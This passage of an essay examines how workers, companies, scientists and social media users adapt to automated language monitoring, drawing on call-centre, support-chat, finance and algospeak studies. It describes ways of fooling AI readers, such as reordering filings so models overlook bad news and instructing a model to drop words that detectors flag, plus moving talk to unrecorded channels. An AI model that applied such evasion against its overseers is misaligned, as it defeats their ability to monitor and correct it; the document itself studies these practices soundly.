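The best direct evidence is an interview in which Miller told Bannon that Comcast's system rewarded words like "ambassador" and "superfast", and the sentence "let me summarize everything we did today". She used them easily and scored exceptionally high. She said many of her colleagues struggled because they had accents, showed little emotion or weren't saying "the magic words". She did not believe she was better at the job than they were.

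If she was right, the scores at her call centre partly measured whether workers used the vocabulary. Some of the phrases are more useful to customers than others. A summary at the end of a call gives the customer a chance to correct a mistake, but calling the internet connection superfast doesn't improve the service. Miller also thought the software was more scientific than her old managers because it covered all her calls. Comcast said that it looked at things like whether a worker was consistently friendly and built a personal connection.

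Other accounts are anecdotal. Basic Income Today reported that one worker claimed to meet the empathy targets just by saying "sorry" a lot. At an insurance call centre, Cogito's software kept prompting a worker to show empathy while she was filling in forms and only half listening. She kept saying "I'm sorry" to a caller who was laughing with joy about the birth of a child. That story reached the reporter through a colleague. Cogito said that its system was highly accurate and that workers could use their own judgement when it made a mistake.

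Call centre workers had an incentive to use the right words before AI scoring. In *Dear Customer Service Centers, Please Stop It With the Scripted Empathy* (Lewis, 2016), a former support worker called Arthur recalled that Comcast marked him down if he didn't say something in a very specific way. Three such marks in a month led to a meeting with the area manager and possibly dismissal. Comcast told Lewis that it gave workers suggested guides, not scripts. A worker in Arthur's position could relax a little if nobody was listening, but not when software scores every call.

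In one account, the change also extended beyond monitored calls. After a case specialist at the insurer MetLife had used Cogito for about a year, her boyfriend told her that she had begun to speak more directly at home, where nobody was scoring her, and without what TIME called the "extra fluff". This is a small, informal test of whether a behaviour lasts when monitoring is removed, and hers did. But a lasting speaking habit isn't necessarily better service, since some customers may have liked the way she spoke before.

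Surveys don't settle whether monitored workers behave better or only learn what the software flags. In Pannini and Benassi's survey, 81.3% of workers were under constant recording, but that figure doesn't show how many of them change their wording or why.

The closest experiment comes from NORC, a research organisation that conducts surveys by telephone. *Evaluating the Impact of Speech Analytics and Interviewer Self-Monitoring* (Hartsough, Rajan and colleagues, 2023) describes how NORC randomly assigned interviewers to three groups. The first had no access to speech-analysis software, the second could see their own automatic scores, and the third also got coaching. Interviewers with access did significantly better on the survey's main performance measure, and NORC saved 4% of their working hours. Regular coaching brought a significant gain only among the weakest quarter of interviewers.

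Among other things, the software scored whether interviewers read the questions word for word. This is part of doing an interviewer's job properly, because different wording can produce different answers. But a customer service worker may say the scored words and do nothing else, which the NORC experiment didn't test for.

There appears to be no controlled evidence on that point. An employer could get some by giving a random half of its workers the list of scored phrases, then comparing their scores and their customers' repeat calls with the other half's.

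### When workers cannot see the criteria

Most employers keep the list of what the software scores to themselves. Managers and software developers usually assured the workers in Pannini and Benassi's research that the software analysed only the technical content of calls. But some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation, and many union representatives suspected that tone or accent might also count.

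Hiding the criteria should make the scores harder to game, since workers can't repeat keywords they don't know, but it also makes it harder for workers to improve. Lise Hildebrand Stern, who worked for the cable company Spectrum, told Bannon that the software marked her down for not using certain keywords, and she never found out which. Her supervisor listened to the calls and told her she seemed to be doing a really good job, but her scores kept falling, and she quit after nine months. Spectrum's parent company said that sentiment analysis was only one part of its reviews and that workers also got feedback from people.

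Two other workers also satisfied people but scored poorly with software. Angela, whose managers used to praise her empathy, got poor emotion scores from Voci's software, and nobody could tell her exactly why. She guessed that it marked her down for her fast, loud speech and for her silences, which came from trying to meet another target for not putting callers on hold. A former Comcast worker with a Filipino accent had ranked among the top 100 for four years in a row, then fell below the required level when AI scoring began, although her supervisor said she was using the right words.

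The supervisors were in effect a second monitor, and they disagreed with the software. They may have been too kind, or the software may have been wrong, but either way the workers did not know what to change. Reporters are most likely to hear from workers like these, since people who understand their scores have less to complain about.

Workers who don't know the criteria will try to guess them and can guess wrong. Miller was convinced that a rising pitch improved her score, and her supervisor had told her that the software measured pitch and tone. Comcast said it had turned those measurements off. If they were already off, she was adjusting her pitch for a measurement that no longer affected her score.

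Secret scoring rules are easier to work out when workers get more feedback. TIME reported that workers at MetLife took an average of 700 calls a week. Suppose a worker sees a score for every call, the scores typically vary by about 15 points, and a certain phrase adds 5. If the worker uses the phrase in 72 calls and omits it in another 72, chance will typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 2.5 points (15 × √(2/72)). A gain of 5 points would start to stand out after those 144 calls, about one day's work. Colleagues who pooled their scores could notice it sooner. A worker who sees only a monthly average can test one change a month, and can't separate its effect from that of other events, such as a price rise that angered customers.

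The same arithmetic applies to a worker who tries to explain faults more clearly and wants to know whether the score responds. But that worker can also learn from customers, who sound relieved or stop asking the same question twice. A worker looking for phrases that raise the score has only the score to go on. So secrecy probably does more to prevent gaming than to prevent improvement, as long as workers still trust what they hear from customers. They may trust the score more, because up to 40% of their variable pay depends on it. *recorded for quality assurance*, an opinion essay in Real Life, argues that workers who can't predict how a system will interpret them end up changing their behaviour as they go to suit its feedback.

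An employer could disclose part of how it scores calls. For example, it could tell workers that it scores whether they explained the next step, without revealing which wordings the software recognises. A manager could give similar guidance by going through a badly scored call with the worker. Some of the call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied allow such reviews, and workers there seemed less hostile to the software when they could easily challenge a score. But many managers had a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked, so they may not be able to explain why a call scored badly.

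## Support workers judged by results after AI suggestions and feedback

Some of the phrases that software teaches help customers, unlike an empty apology. When a customer can't log in, a worker can copy a question about the caps lock key from a screen, and the question may solve the problem. Asking it is part of doing the job well, so a worker who learns to ask it from software has improved.

Researchers have looked for better results, such as more problems solved or more money collected, at a software company, a lender and an online shop.

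### Suggested replies at a software company

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 workers who gave technical support by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small businesses in the United States. A typical chat took 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. The company gave 1,636 of the workers an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021.

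The assistant read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", along with links to technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether a top performer had handled them, and had also trained it to favour empathetic replies.

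The developer could train only a few workers a week to use the assistant, so members of the same team got it at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's results after getting access with the change among workers who didn't have it. Access raised problems solved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed, so workers don't seem to have sped up by giving up on customers. In an early pilot, 22 workers whom the company had picked at random made similar gains, which suggests that the results aren't explained by managers giving the assistant first to workers who were about to improve anyway.

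With the AI assistant, the weakest fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour. The top fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

Weaker workers also came to write more like stronger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar chats were in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The score between the top and bottom fifths of workers was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. But they measured this while the assistant was running, so if a strong and a weak worker both pasted in the same suggestion, their chats would become more alike even if neither had learned anything. Changes in what customers asked about could also affect the scores, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues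 call this evidence only suggestive.

Other results suggest that the assistant supplied useful fixes as well as pleasant phrases. It shortened chats about fairly rare problems by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones, payroll and account access. Suggested fixes would explain this difference because they save the most time when the worker doesn't already know them, while pleasant phrases should save about as much time on any topic.

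Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used a classifier to score the sentiment of the chats from −1 to 1. Workers' messages already averaged about 0.9 and rose by only 0.02. Customers' messages rose by 0.18, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. An employer that tied pay to workers' sentiment scores would have seen almost none of this improvement.

Problems solved per hour is an imperfect measure of outcomes because the company also rewarded it. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, and the bonuses usually depended on chats per hour and the share resolved. Workers therefore had a reason to get chats counted as resolved even if the customer's problem remained. Requests for a manager are harder for workers to manipulate because customers make them.

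### When the suggestions disappeared

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats in which it made no suggestions was normally 30% to 40%, but rose to almost 100% that morning.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the largest of these outages as a removal test, comparing how long chats took during outages with how long they took before workers first had the assistant. When the assistant was working, chats became 10% to 15% shorter almost as soon as a worker got access. During outages, the change depended on how long the worker had been using the assistant. Workers who lost the suggestions after one month were not much faster than before they had the assistant, but those who lost them after three months were faster.

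The gain also depended on how closely workers had followed the assistant's suggestions. During outages, chats became much shorter for the third of workers who had followed them most closely in their first month, but no shorter for the third who had followed them least, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think workers learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted.

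Ordinary experience could also make workers faster, so the analysis adjusted for how many months each worker had been in the job. Customers may also have had easier problems during outages. One sign of this is that chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages, a bigger drop than when the assistant was working. The estimates are noisy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that outages were rare and not necessarily random. But easier problems should also have helped the workers who ignored the suggestions, and those workers got no faster.

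Differences between the workers are harder to rule out. Those who are keen to learn may follow more suggestions and also learn faster from managers and customers. Some workers may have kept the assistant during an outage, since a crash could leave those already signed in unaffected. Close followers would then look faster because they were still getting help. This can't have mattered much on September 10, when almost every chat went without suggestions, but other outages may have been less complete.

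The test could also understate what workers had learned if losing the assistant discouraged them. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, found that an AI tool at a meal-delivery company improved the mood of workers who only answered chats. The tool worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels, apparently because working without it now seemed worse by comparison.

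The biggest gap is that, in the outage test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues knew how long each chat lasted but not whether it solved the problem. A worker who had learned to end chats early would therefore look the same as one who had learned to diagnose faults. Workers seem to have kept their speed without the suggestions, but the test can't show whether they also kept the quality of their help.

During an outage, workers also lost only the software's help. Their bonuses for speed continued, so they had as much reason to be quick as before. By contrast, when hospitals stopped using their badges, staff lost one of their reasons to wash their hands. The outages therefore test whether workers could still do better without the software, and provide little evidence about whether people behave well when nobody is checking.

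### Feedback on debt-collection calls

Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied an AI system that monitored employees at a large financial company in Asia. The employees phoned borrowers who were more than 15 days late with a payment. The system transcribed their calls, compared them with examples of good practice and flagged mistakes, such as giving vague information or insulting the borrower. It then suggested better wording for each mistake.

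The company ran a month-long experiment with 265 new workers who were still on probation. It randomly chose whether the AI system or one of six experienced managers reviewed a worker's calls. Separately, it randomly chose whether to tell the worker that the feedback came from the AI or from a manager, so about half the workers were told something untrue. Every worker made 100 calls a day to a randomly assigned list of borrowers and received a daily email about five of those calls. The managers did not know what the workers had been told.

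| Who reviewed the calls | Whom the company named | Average collected per day, in local currency |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 |

Workers who got feedback from AI collected 12.9% more than workers who got it from managers. Workers who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. A company that used AI and told its workers could therefore expect to collect about 7% more than one that openly used managers.

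The amount collected is good evidence because the AI system judged transcripts, not payments. A worker can't bring in a payment with wording that only improves the software's assessment. But the amount collected is an incomplete measure of a debt collector's conduct. Frightening borrowers might bring in money too, and Tong and colleagues did not measure how borrowers felt about the calls.

Tong and colleagues also counted the mistakes that reviewers flagged in a worker's first week but no longer found in the fourth. There were about 16 per worker with AI feedback and 6 with feedback from managers, but the AI had flagged more than twice as many mistakes to begin with. The fall in flags alone could mean that workers improved or that they only learned to avoid being flagged. The extra money makes real improvement more likely, although the experiment can't show that correcting those particular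 mistakes brought it in.

The feedback was equally detailed whichever source the company named, so worse advice can't explain the loss from naming the AI. In a survey afterwards, workers who had been told the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about being replaced. They also corrected fewer mistakes. The loss was clear among workers with up to three months at the company but not among those who had been there longer, though these groups were small.

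Every worker in the experiment received feedback from someone, so the experiment compares two monitors. It can't show how much better either one was than no monitor.

### Happier customers who still come back

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested an AI assistant at Alibaba on 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. The workers helped online shoppers with refunds, exchanges and deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, a random half had the assistant, which at the start of each chat suggested what the problem was and how to solve it.

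Workers with access to the assistant identified the problem 8% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, normally about 38%, did not change. The margin of error was about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the study would have detected even a modest improvement. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new powers, so those who weren't allowed to approve refunds still couldn't.

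The higher ratings may have reflected a real improvement. When workers used the assistant, customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer photographs, so getting help took them less effort. Alibaba needed both measures to see that it had made the conversation better without solving more problems.

Ni and colleagues then divided the workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

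| Workers by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Change in their rating after getting access | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25% | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 22% | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18% | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Top fifth | 18% | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The assistant seems to have helped the weakest workers a great deal and harmed the best, but the true differences between the fifths may be much smaller. Some workers would have been in the top fifth partly because they happened to get generous customers that month, and their ratings would probably have fallen the next month anyway. Ratings in the lowest fifth would have tended to rise for the same reason. Comparing each fifth with workers in the same fifth who had no assistant should remove this effect, because their ratings would drift in the same way. But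 the estimated effects are close to the raw changes, so the comparison subtracted little drift and probably didn't remove it all.

This problem affects the evidence on repeat contacts less, because Ni and colleagues did not use repeat contacts to sort the workers. Among the top fifth of workers, access to the assistant raised the share of customers who came back within three days by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. When they used it, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly later in a conversation, though the increase in time away was only weakly distinguishable from chance.

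Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that quality fell slightly among the top fifth of workers, but they too had ranked workers partly by the measures that later fell. They found no strong sign of drift in problems solved per hour, though drift could still have affected resolution rates or satisfaction. Both studies therefore suggest some harm to the best workers, but may overstate it.

### Advice and penalties

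Workers at the software company and Alibaba were free to ignore suggestions. At the lender, the managers who gave feedback had no say over promotion or dismissal, although workers on probation may not have been sure of that. None of the studies describes a penalty for using the wrong words.

This gives workers a different reason to adopt the software's language. Using a suggested phrase that doesn't help the customer saves a worker a little typing at most, but it earns money if a score that affects pay counts the phrase. Penalties should therefore lead to more empty phrases than advice does. Even advice may lead to some, since the best workers at the software company came to follow suggestions as often as everyone else, although the quality of their work fell slightly.

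The support workers also had little to hide. If they didn't know how to fix a payroll error, a suggestion could teach them. The telephone fundraisers who reported false pledges already knew they shouldn't, so better advice would not have helped. Many penalties target conduct that people know is wrong, and insulting borrowers is probably the closest example among the mistakes flagged at the lender.

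The studies show that workers can move towards the wording an AI suggests and also get better at the job, so an employer whose staff start to sound alike can't assume they are gaming the software. The lender could test the added effect of penalties by repeating its experiment with AI feedback for everyone and telling a random half of the workers that flagged mistakes will count against them at the end of probation. If flags fell further in that half but those workers collected no more money than the other half, they would probably have learned to avoid extra flags without getting better at the job.

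## Professional writing that avoids flagged words

Investors also score the language of companies listed on US stock exchanges. Their software rates the tone of annual and quarterly reports soon after they appear, and some funds trade on the result. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined whether companies choose their words to suit this software. Luke Ellis, who ran the Man Group, a hedge fund company that itself trades using AI, has admitted taking coaching to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up.

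### Estimating how many readers are machines

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, publishes company reports online and has released logs of which internet addresses downloaded each report between 2003 and mid-2017. Cao and colleagues counted an address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders they could identify as investors were hedge funds that trade using computer models, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

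An investor can download a report without analysing it, so these figures are an upper limit on machine reading. Cao and colleagues estimated how many machine readers a company could expect for its next report by averaging the machine downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. The wording of the new report can't have influenced that average.

### Two lists of negative words

Researchers used to measure the tone of company reports with a Harvard psychological dictionary made for general English. It classifies "liability" as negative, although every company's balance sheet lists liabilities. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald found that almost three-quarters of the dictionary's negative words aren't usually negative in finance, and they published a list of words that are, such as "restatement" and "misstatement". Their list became the leading one for software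 that scores company reports.

The new list gave Cao and colleagues a natural experiment, because it changed which words the monitor flagged at a time the companies didn't choose. Finance papers typically take about three years to reach print, and the wait varies a lot, so the list is unlikely to have come out just when companies with many machine readers were about to change their style anyway. If these companies were writing for software, they should have cut the newly listed words after 2011. They had no new reason to cut the Harvard words, which had been available to researchers since the 1990s.

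Some companies could have reacted before 2011, because Loughran and McDonald had put a draft online in 2009. However, other researchers cited it only 10 times before 2011, compared with 243 times by 2013.

In simplified form, Cao and colleagues estimated

negative words per 100 = β × (expected machine downloads × after 2011) + other terms

The other terms account for the year, the number of human downloads, and the company's size, profits, growth and share returns. Some versions also account for each company's usual style. β then measures how much more the wording changed after 2011 at companies with many machine readers than at companies with few.

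For each standard deviation of extra machine readership, reports had 0.09 to 0.11 fewer Loughran–McDonald negative words per 100 after 2011. The average was 1.63 per 100, so a 40,000-word report would have about 35 to 44 fewer, out of roughly 650. The count of negative words from the older Harvard dictionary did not fall. It rose by about 0.05 per 100 words when Cao and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which would fit companies replacing newly listed words with synonyms that only the Harvard dictionary treats as negative.

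Until 2011, the gap between the two counts followed the same trend in the third of reports most read by machines and the third least read by them. The trends then diverged. Companies with many machine readers also cut back on other words that Loughran and McDonald had listed, including words about lawsuits ("claimant"), uncertainty ("approximate") and strong or weak confidence ("must", "possibly"). Lawsuit words fell by about 0.10 per 100 words, from an average of 0.97.

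### Better news or better wording?

Among words that are negative only on the newer list, those that companies dropped most include "restatement", "declined", "misstatement", "late" and "alleged". The ten largest falls between 2004–2010 and 2012–2016 ranged from 10% to 35%. Many of these words describe events, and companies have less reason to write "restatement" when they correct their past accounts less often. The earlier period also included the financial crisis.

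The Harvard comparison is supposed to test whether companies simply had better news, which should reduce negative words of every kind. It does so only partly, because most of the Harvard words aren't negative in finance. A company could have an excellent year and still write "liability" as often as before. The Harvard count might therefore stay flat whether the company's condition had improved or it had only changed its wording.

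Other checks are more convincing. Cao and colleagues adjusted for actual restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the results held. For better news to explain the results, it would also have had to occur mainly at companies with many machine readers, starting just after 2011.

Which companies changed their wording most also suggests that the changes were deliberate. Companies about to raise much more money than the year before cut the listed words more than others. Those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less, presumably because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Companies raising money may have had better prospects, but that doesn't explain why companies at higher risk of lawsuits cut the words less.

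Cao and colleagues also found that the Loughran–McDonald count became worse at predicting share returns after 2011. This would be expected if companies had learned to describe bad news in unlisted words, because the count would miss more of it. But published methods for predicting share prices often stop working anyway, because investors start trading on them.

So the companies probably changed their descriptions more than their condition, though they changed only about one negative word in twenty. They may not have meant to mislead anyone. A list of words that alarm financial readers is useful to anyone writing for investors, whether people or software will read the text, and a writer may drop "late" because another word is more exact. Companies with many machine readers also formatted their tables so that software could extract the figures more easily, which Cao and colleagues consider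 harmless or even welcome.

### A better reader, and a listener

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of word order and context. Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial text to score the section of annual reports where managers discuss their results. Swapping one word for a synonym is less likely to change this score than one based on a word list. The download logs had ended, so they estimated machine readership from a company's investors, using measures such as the share owned by firms that had advertised AI jobs. Between 2016–2017 and 2019, companies with more of these investors reduced their share of negative sentences relative to other companies.

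This shows that the pattern wasn't limited to one word list, but the evidence covers only one year after BERT's release. The financial version of BERT didn't come out until 2020, so companies couldn't have tested their 2019 drafts on it, though they could have used other software built on the original. The model is therefore something like a second monitor, and if it classifies fewer sentences as negative, the news may have improved or the companies may have rewritten whole sentences. Running the model on reports from before and after 2011 would be more informative. If the companies with many machine readers had cut the listed words but kept as many negative sentences, they would have changed only their vocabulary.

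Cao and colleagues also had software rate executives' voices in 43,462 conference calls about company earnings from 2010 to 2016. Each additional standard deviation of machine readership went with a voice that sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive and slightly more excited. Adjusting for whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts made almost no difference, so good results that quarter don't explain it. But this test has no equivalent of the 2011 publication, so it can't rule out that executives sounded cheerful because they knew of good prospects that weren't yet in the earnings, or because companies that attract machine readers also pay for better speech coaching.

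### Reports written for language models

Investors now also use general-purpose language models. *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026) summarises a May 2026 survey of 100 large investors, in which 16% said they used AI all the time to analyse earnings call transcripts.

A language model can usually recognise bad news in any wording, so companies need other ways to obscure it. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students practise this by reordering a report without rewriting it. They might move section seven to the front, for example, because some models pay less attention to the middle of a long document. Other students then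 try to undo the bias. The bad news is all still in the report, and a patient human reader would find it. Bloomberg names no company that drafts filings this way, so it's hard to say how common the practice is.

Attempts to measure the practice are still rough. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025), by Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes a study of 80 management discussions from 20 large companies. ChatGPT and Gemini scored each one for signs that the company had written it for machines, such as keywords, rigid structure and an impersonal tone. The scores rose steadily from 2021 to 2024. A second score, for possible manipulation, was higher at companies with weak finances. That link comes partly from how the score is defined, because upbeat language despite poor results raises it, and a company with good results can't show that sign.

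Companies have started drafting with AI, which could also be an innocent explanation for the rise in the first score. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than other language. But managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it, and it did not seem to help them mislead. AI drafting may still make reports less informative. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than 5 million sentences in which US companies described their risks. AI-generated sentences increased by 38% after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and investors seemed to learn less from the sections that used more AI.

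Companies can also say less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compared companies whose analysts had technical backgrounds, and so were more likely to use AI, with companies whose analysts did not. After ChatGPT's launch, the first group cut its voluntary forecasts of future results by 19.8% of the average rate. The study attributes this to AI sometimes inventing information about companies that have said nothing, which leaves investors unsure whether silence means bad news and less trusting of real forecasts. The effect was stronger at companies with foreign operations, which are harder for AI to interpret. However, the arrival of AI may also have made those companies' futures harder to predict, which would be a good reason for managers to publish fewer forecasts.

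### Google's advice on words and chats

Courts and regulators can demand the messages that a company's employees send each other. In a 2011 training presentation on competition law, Google told its search team to avoid referring to "market share" or "dominance", discussing "scale" and "network effects", and using metaphors about war or sport. Judge Amit Mehta cited this advice in *United States v. Google*, where he ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search.

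Lawyers have good reasons to give such advice. An engineer who writes that a new feature will "crush" a rival may mean only that it is very good, but a jury could take it as evidence of an illegal plan. But the same advice also helps a company that does have an illegal plan keep evidence of it out of its records. Mehta wrote that the case lacked the blatant messages seen in earlier monopoly cases and that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively", not to create bad evidence.

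His ruling relied heavily on Google's contracts, which employees could not reword. These contracts with Apple and others made Google's search engine the default on their devices and browsers, and Google paid $26.3 billion for such deals in 2021. As an outcome test, the contracts show that Google continued the conduct in question while it was telling staff which words to avoid. The training may still have done some good, because employees who learned from it what the law forbids may have dropped worse ideas that a court would never hear about.

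Google also set many internal chats to delete automatically after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. Many companies delete old messages automatically to save storage or protect privacy, which is usually lawful until they expect a lawsuit. But Google left employees to decide whether to keep their chats even when it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a case about Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had failed in that duty. He allowed the jury to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found against the company.

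Mehta criticised the deletions but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have changed his decision. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google in a case about online advertising, wrote that the company's disregard of the rules on evidence might well deserve sanctions, but she too could decide the case without them. None of the judges who criticised Google could know what the deleted chats said.

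### Bank staff on private phones

Brokerage firms in the United States must keep their employees' business messages, partly so that regulators can look for misconduct. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage business admitted that its staff, including senior managers, had often discussed business over WhatsApp, text message and personal email, and that it had not kept those messages. JPMorgan paid $200 million in penalties to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In September 2022 the two regulators announced about $1.8 billion in further penalties against other large firms, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

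Moving a conversation to an unmonitored channel, called displacement, defeats a monitor more thoroughly than rewording does. If a trader uses a code word in a recorded chat, the bank can search the chat again when it learns the code or buys better software, but it has no copy of a WhatsApp message on a private phone. Google's deleted chats also left no copy to search, although employees had sent them on the company's own system.

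Bank staff may have moved to private channels for reasons other than having something to hide. Clients may prefer to text, and many staff worked from home during the pandemic. The regulators penalised firms for failing to keep and supervise messages, which doesn't require proof that the messages contained fraud. A penalty therefore shows that employees used private channels, but not that they behaved worse there.

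Enforcement later became less certain. In September 2024 two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, called for a new approach, arguing that even firms that try hard can't capture every message. The SEC still announced penalties of more than $63 million against 12 firms in January 2025, but Uyeda became its acting chairman a week later.

Penalty counts, like flag counts, can't show on their own how staff behave. Weaker enforcement would amount to a removal test, since staff who had returned to the recorded channels might drift away again. But banks can't count messages on private phones without collecting the phones. If business talk on the recorded channels fell while trading didn't, that would be a rough sign that some of it had moved elsewhere.

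### The fall of "delve"

Scientists who write with AI are monitored more mildly, by readers who think less of a paper that sounds machine-written. Words that ChatGPT favours became much more common in research papers after its launch. In March and April 2024, two widely cited studies listed some of these words, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". "Delve" became notorious around the same time.

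Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words month by month in the summaries of about 1.3 million papers posted online between 2018 and 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline almost as soon as researchers pointed out that ChatGPT favours them. But "significant" and "additionally", which it also favours, kept rising, and "is" and "are", which it tends to avoid, kept falling. Geng and Trotta conclude that people were probably still using AI but had started removing its best-known words, much as social media users replace banned ones.

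The AI models may have changed instead. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and other researchers suggested that this caused the decline. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began in April, before the release. But the gap is only a month, and it does little to explain why the words stayed rare afterwards. Geng and Trotta also point out that they had named "significant" in April 2024, in a paper cited far less than the other two. Fewer authors would have known to avoid it, and such a common word wouldn't make readers suspicious anyway.

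Newer counts confirm the split. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers and found 796 words that surged after 2022. Only 71 words rose and then dropped, including "delve", which peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The appendix to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of summaries in journals published by MDPI that contain each word.

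| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

Estimates of AI use based on "delve" would show a drop of more than half in 2025, while estimates based on "enhance" would show continued growth. Publicity alone doesn't explain the table, because Geng and Trotta had named "crucial" and "enhance" in the same little-cited paper, yet "crucial" fell in 2025 while "enhance" kept rising. Changes in the models could account for the difference. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models favour "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and that both words became noticeably more common than expected only in 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues consider the fall of "delve" consistent with both new models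 and public awareness, and both probably contributed.

Scientists kept using AI after "delve" declined. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that AI influenced 26.9% of summaries in that field in 2025. The estimate is based on how much more often certain words appeared in summaries from 2025 than in those from 2022, so it may include summaries by people who picked up the words from reading other papers.

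Geng and Trotta also tried a second monitor, Binoculars, a program meant to detect machine-written text. Its average scores for real summaries did not change over the years. But its scores also hardly changed when Geng and Trotta had an AI model revise the summaries, so it would probably have missed a real change in how they were written. When they asked the model to avoid four of the telltale words while revising, it used them less often but didn't drop them completely, so an author can remove most such words with one extra line of instruction.

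Whether this is misconduct depends on what an author used the AI for. A scientist who uses it to correct grammar in a second language has a fair reason to remove a word that might lead reviewers to dismiss the work. Replacing "delve into" with "examine" also makes a sentence plainer, and an author checking a draft for such phrases may catch a factual error.

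## Social media users who replace banned words

Geng and Trotta compared scientists who cut "delve" to social media users who replace banned words. The practice is so common among those users that it has a name, algospeak. They alter or swap words to try to get past automated moderation, software that looks for posts that break a platform's rules and removes or hides them. Users write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill". Some wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", which TikTok's text-to-speech feature read aloud as "le dollar bean". The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun told Yates (2024), in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, that lesbian users then adopted "le dollar bean" as a name for themselves.

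Algospeak tends to go in a cycle. A platform restricts a word, users find another way to write it, their audience learns what the new version means, and the platform eventually restricts that too. A replacement has to differ enough from the restricted word to get past the software but still be clear enough for people to understand. As more people come to understand it, the platform becomes more likely to notice it.

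### Instagram's restricted hashtags

In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. People could still post the banned tags, but searches for them returned nothing. Other tags stayed searchable, with a warning and links to sources of help.

Stevie Chancellor and her colleagues studied how Instagram users responded to the bans, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms" but replaced them with new spellings. Counting only the banned tags would have made the policy look almost perfectly effective, but the 17 restricted tags had an average of about 40 variants each, and one had 107.

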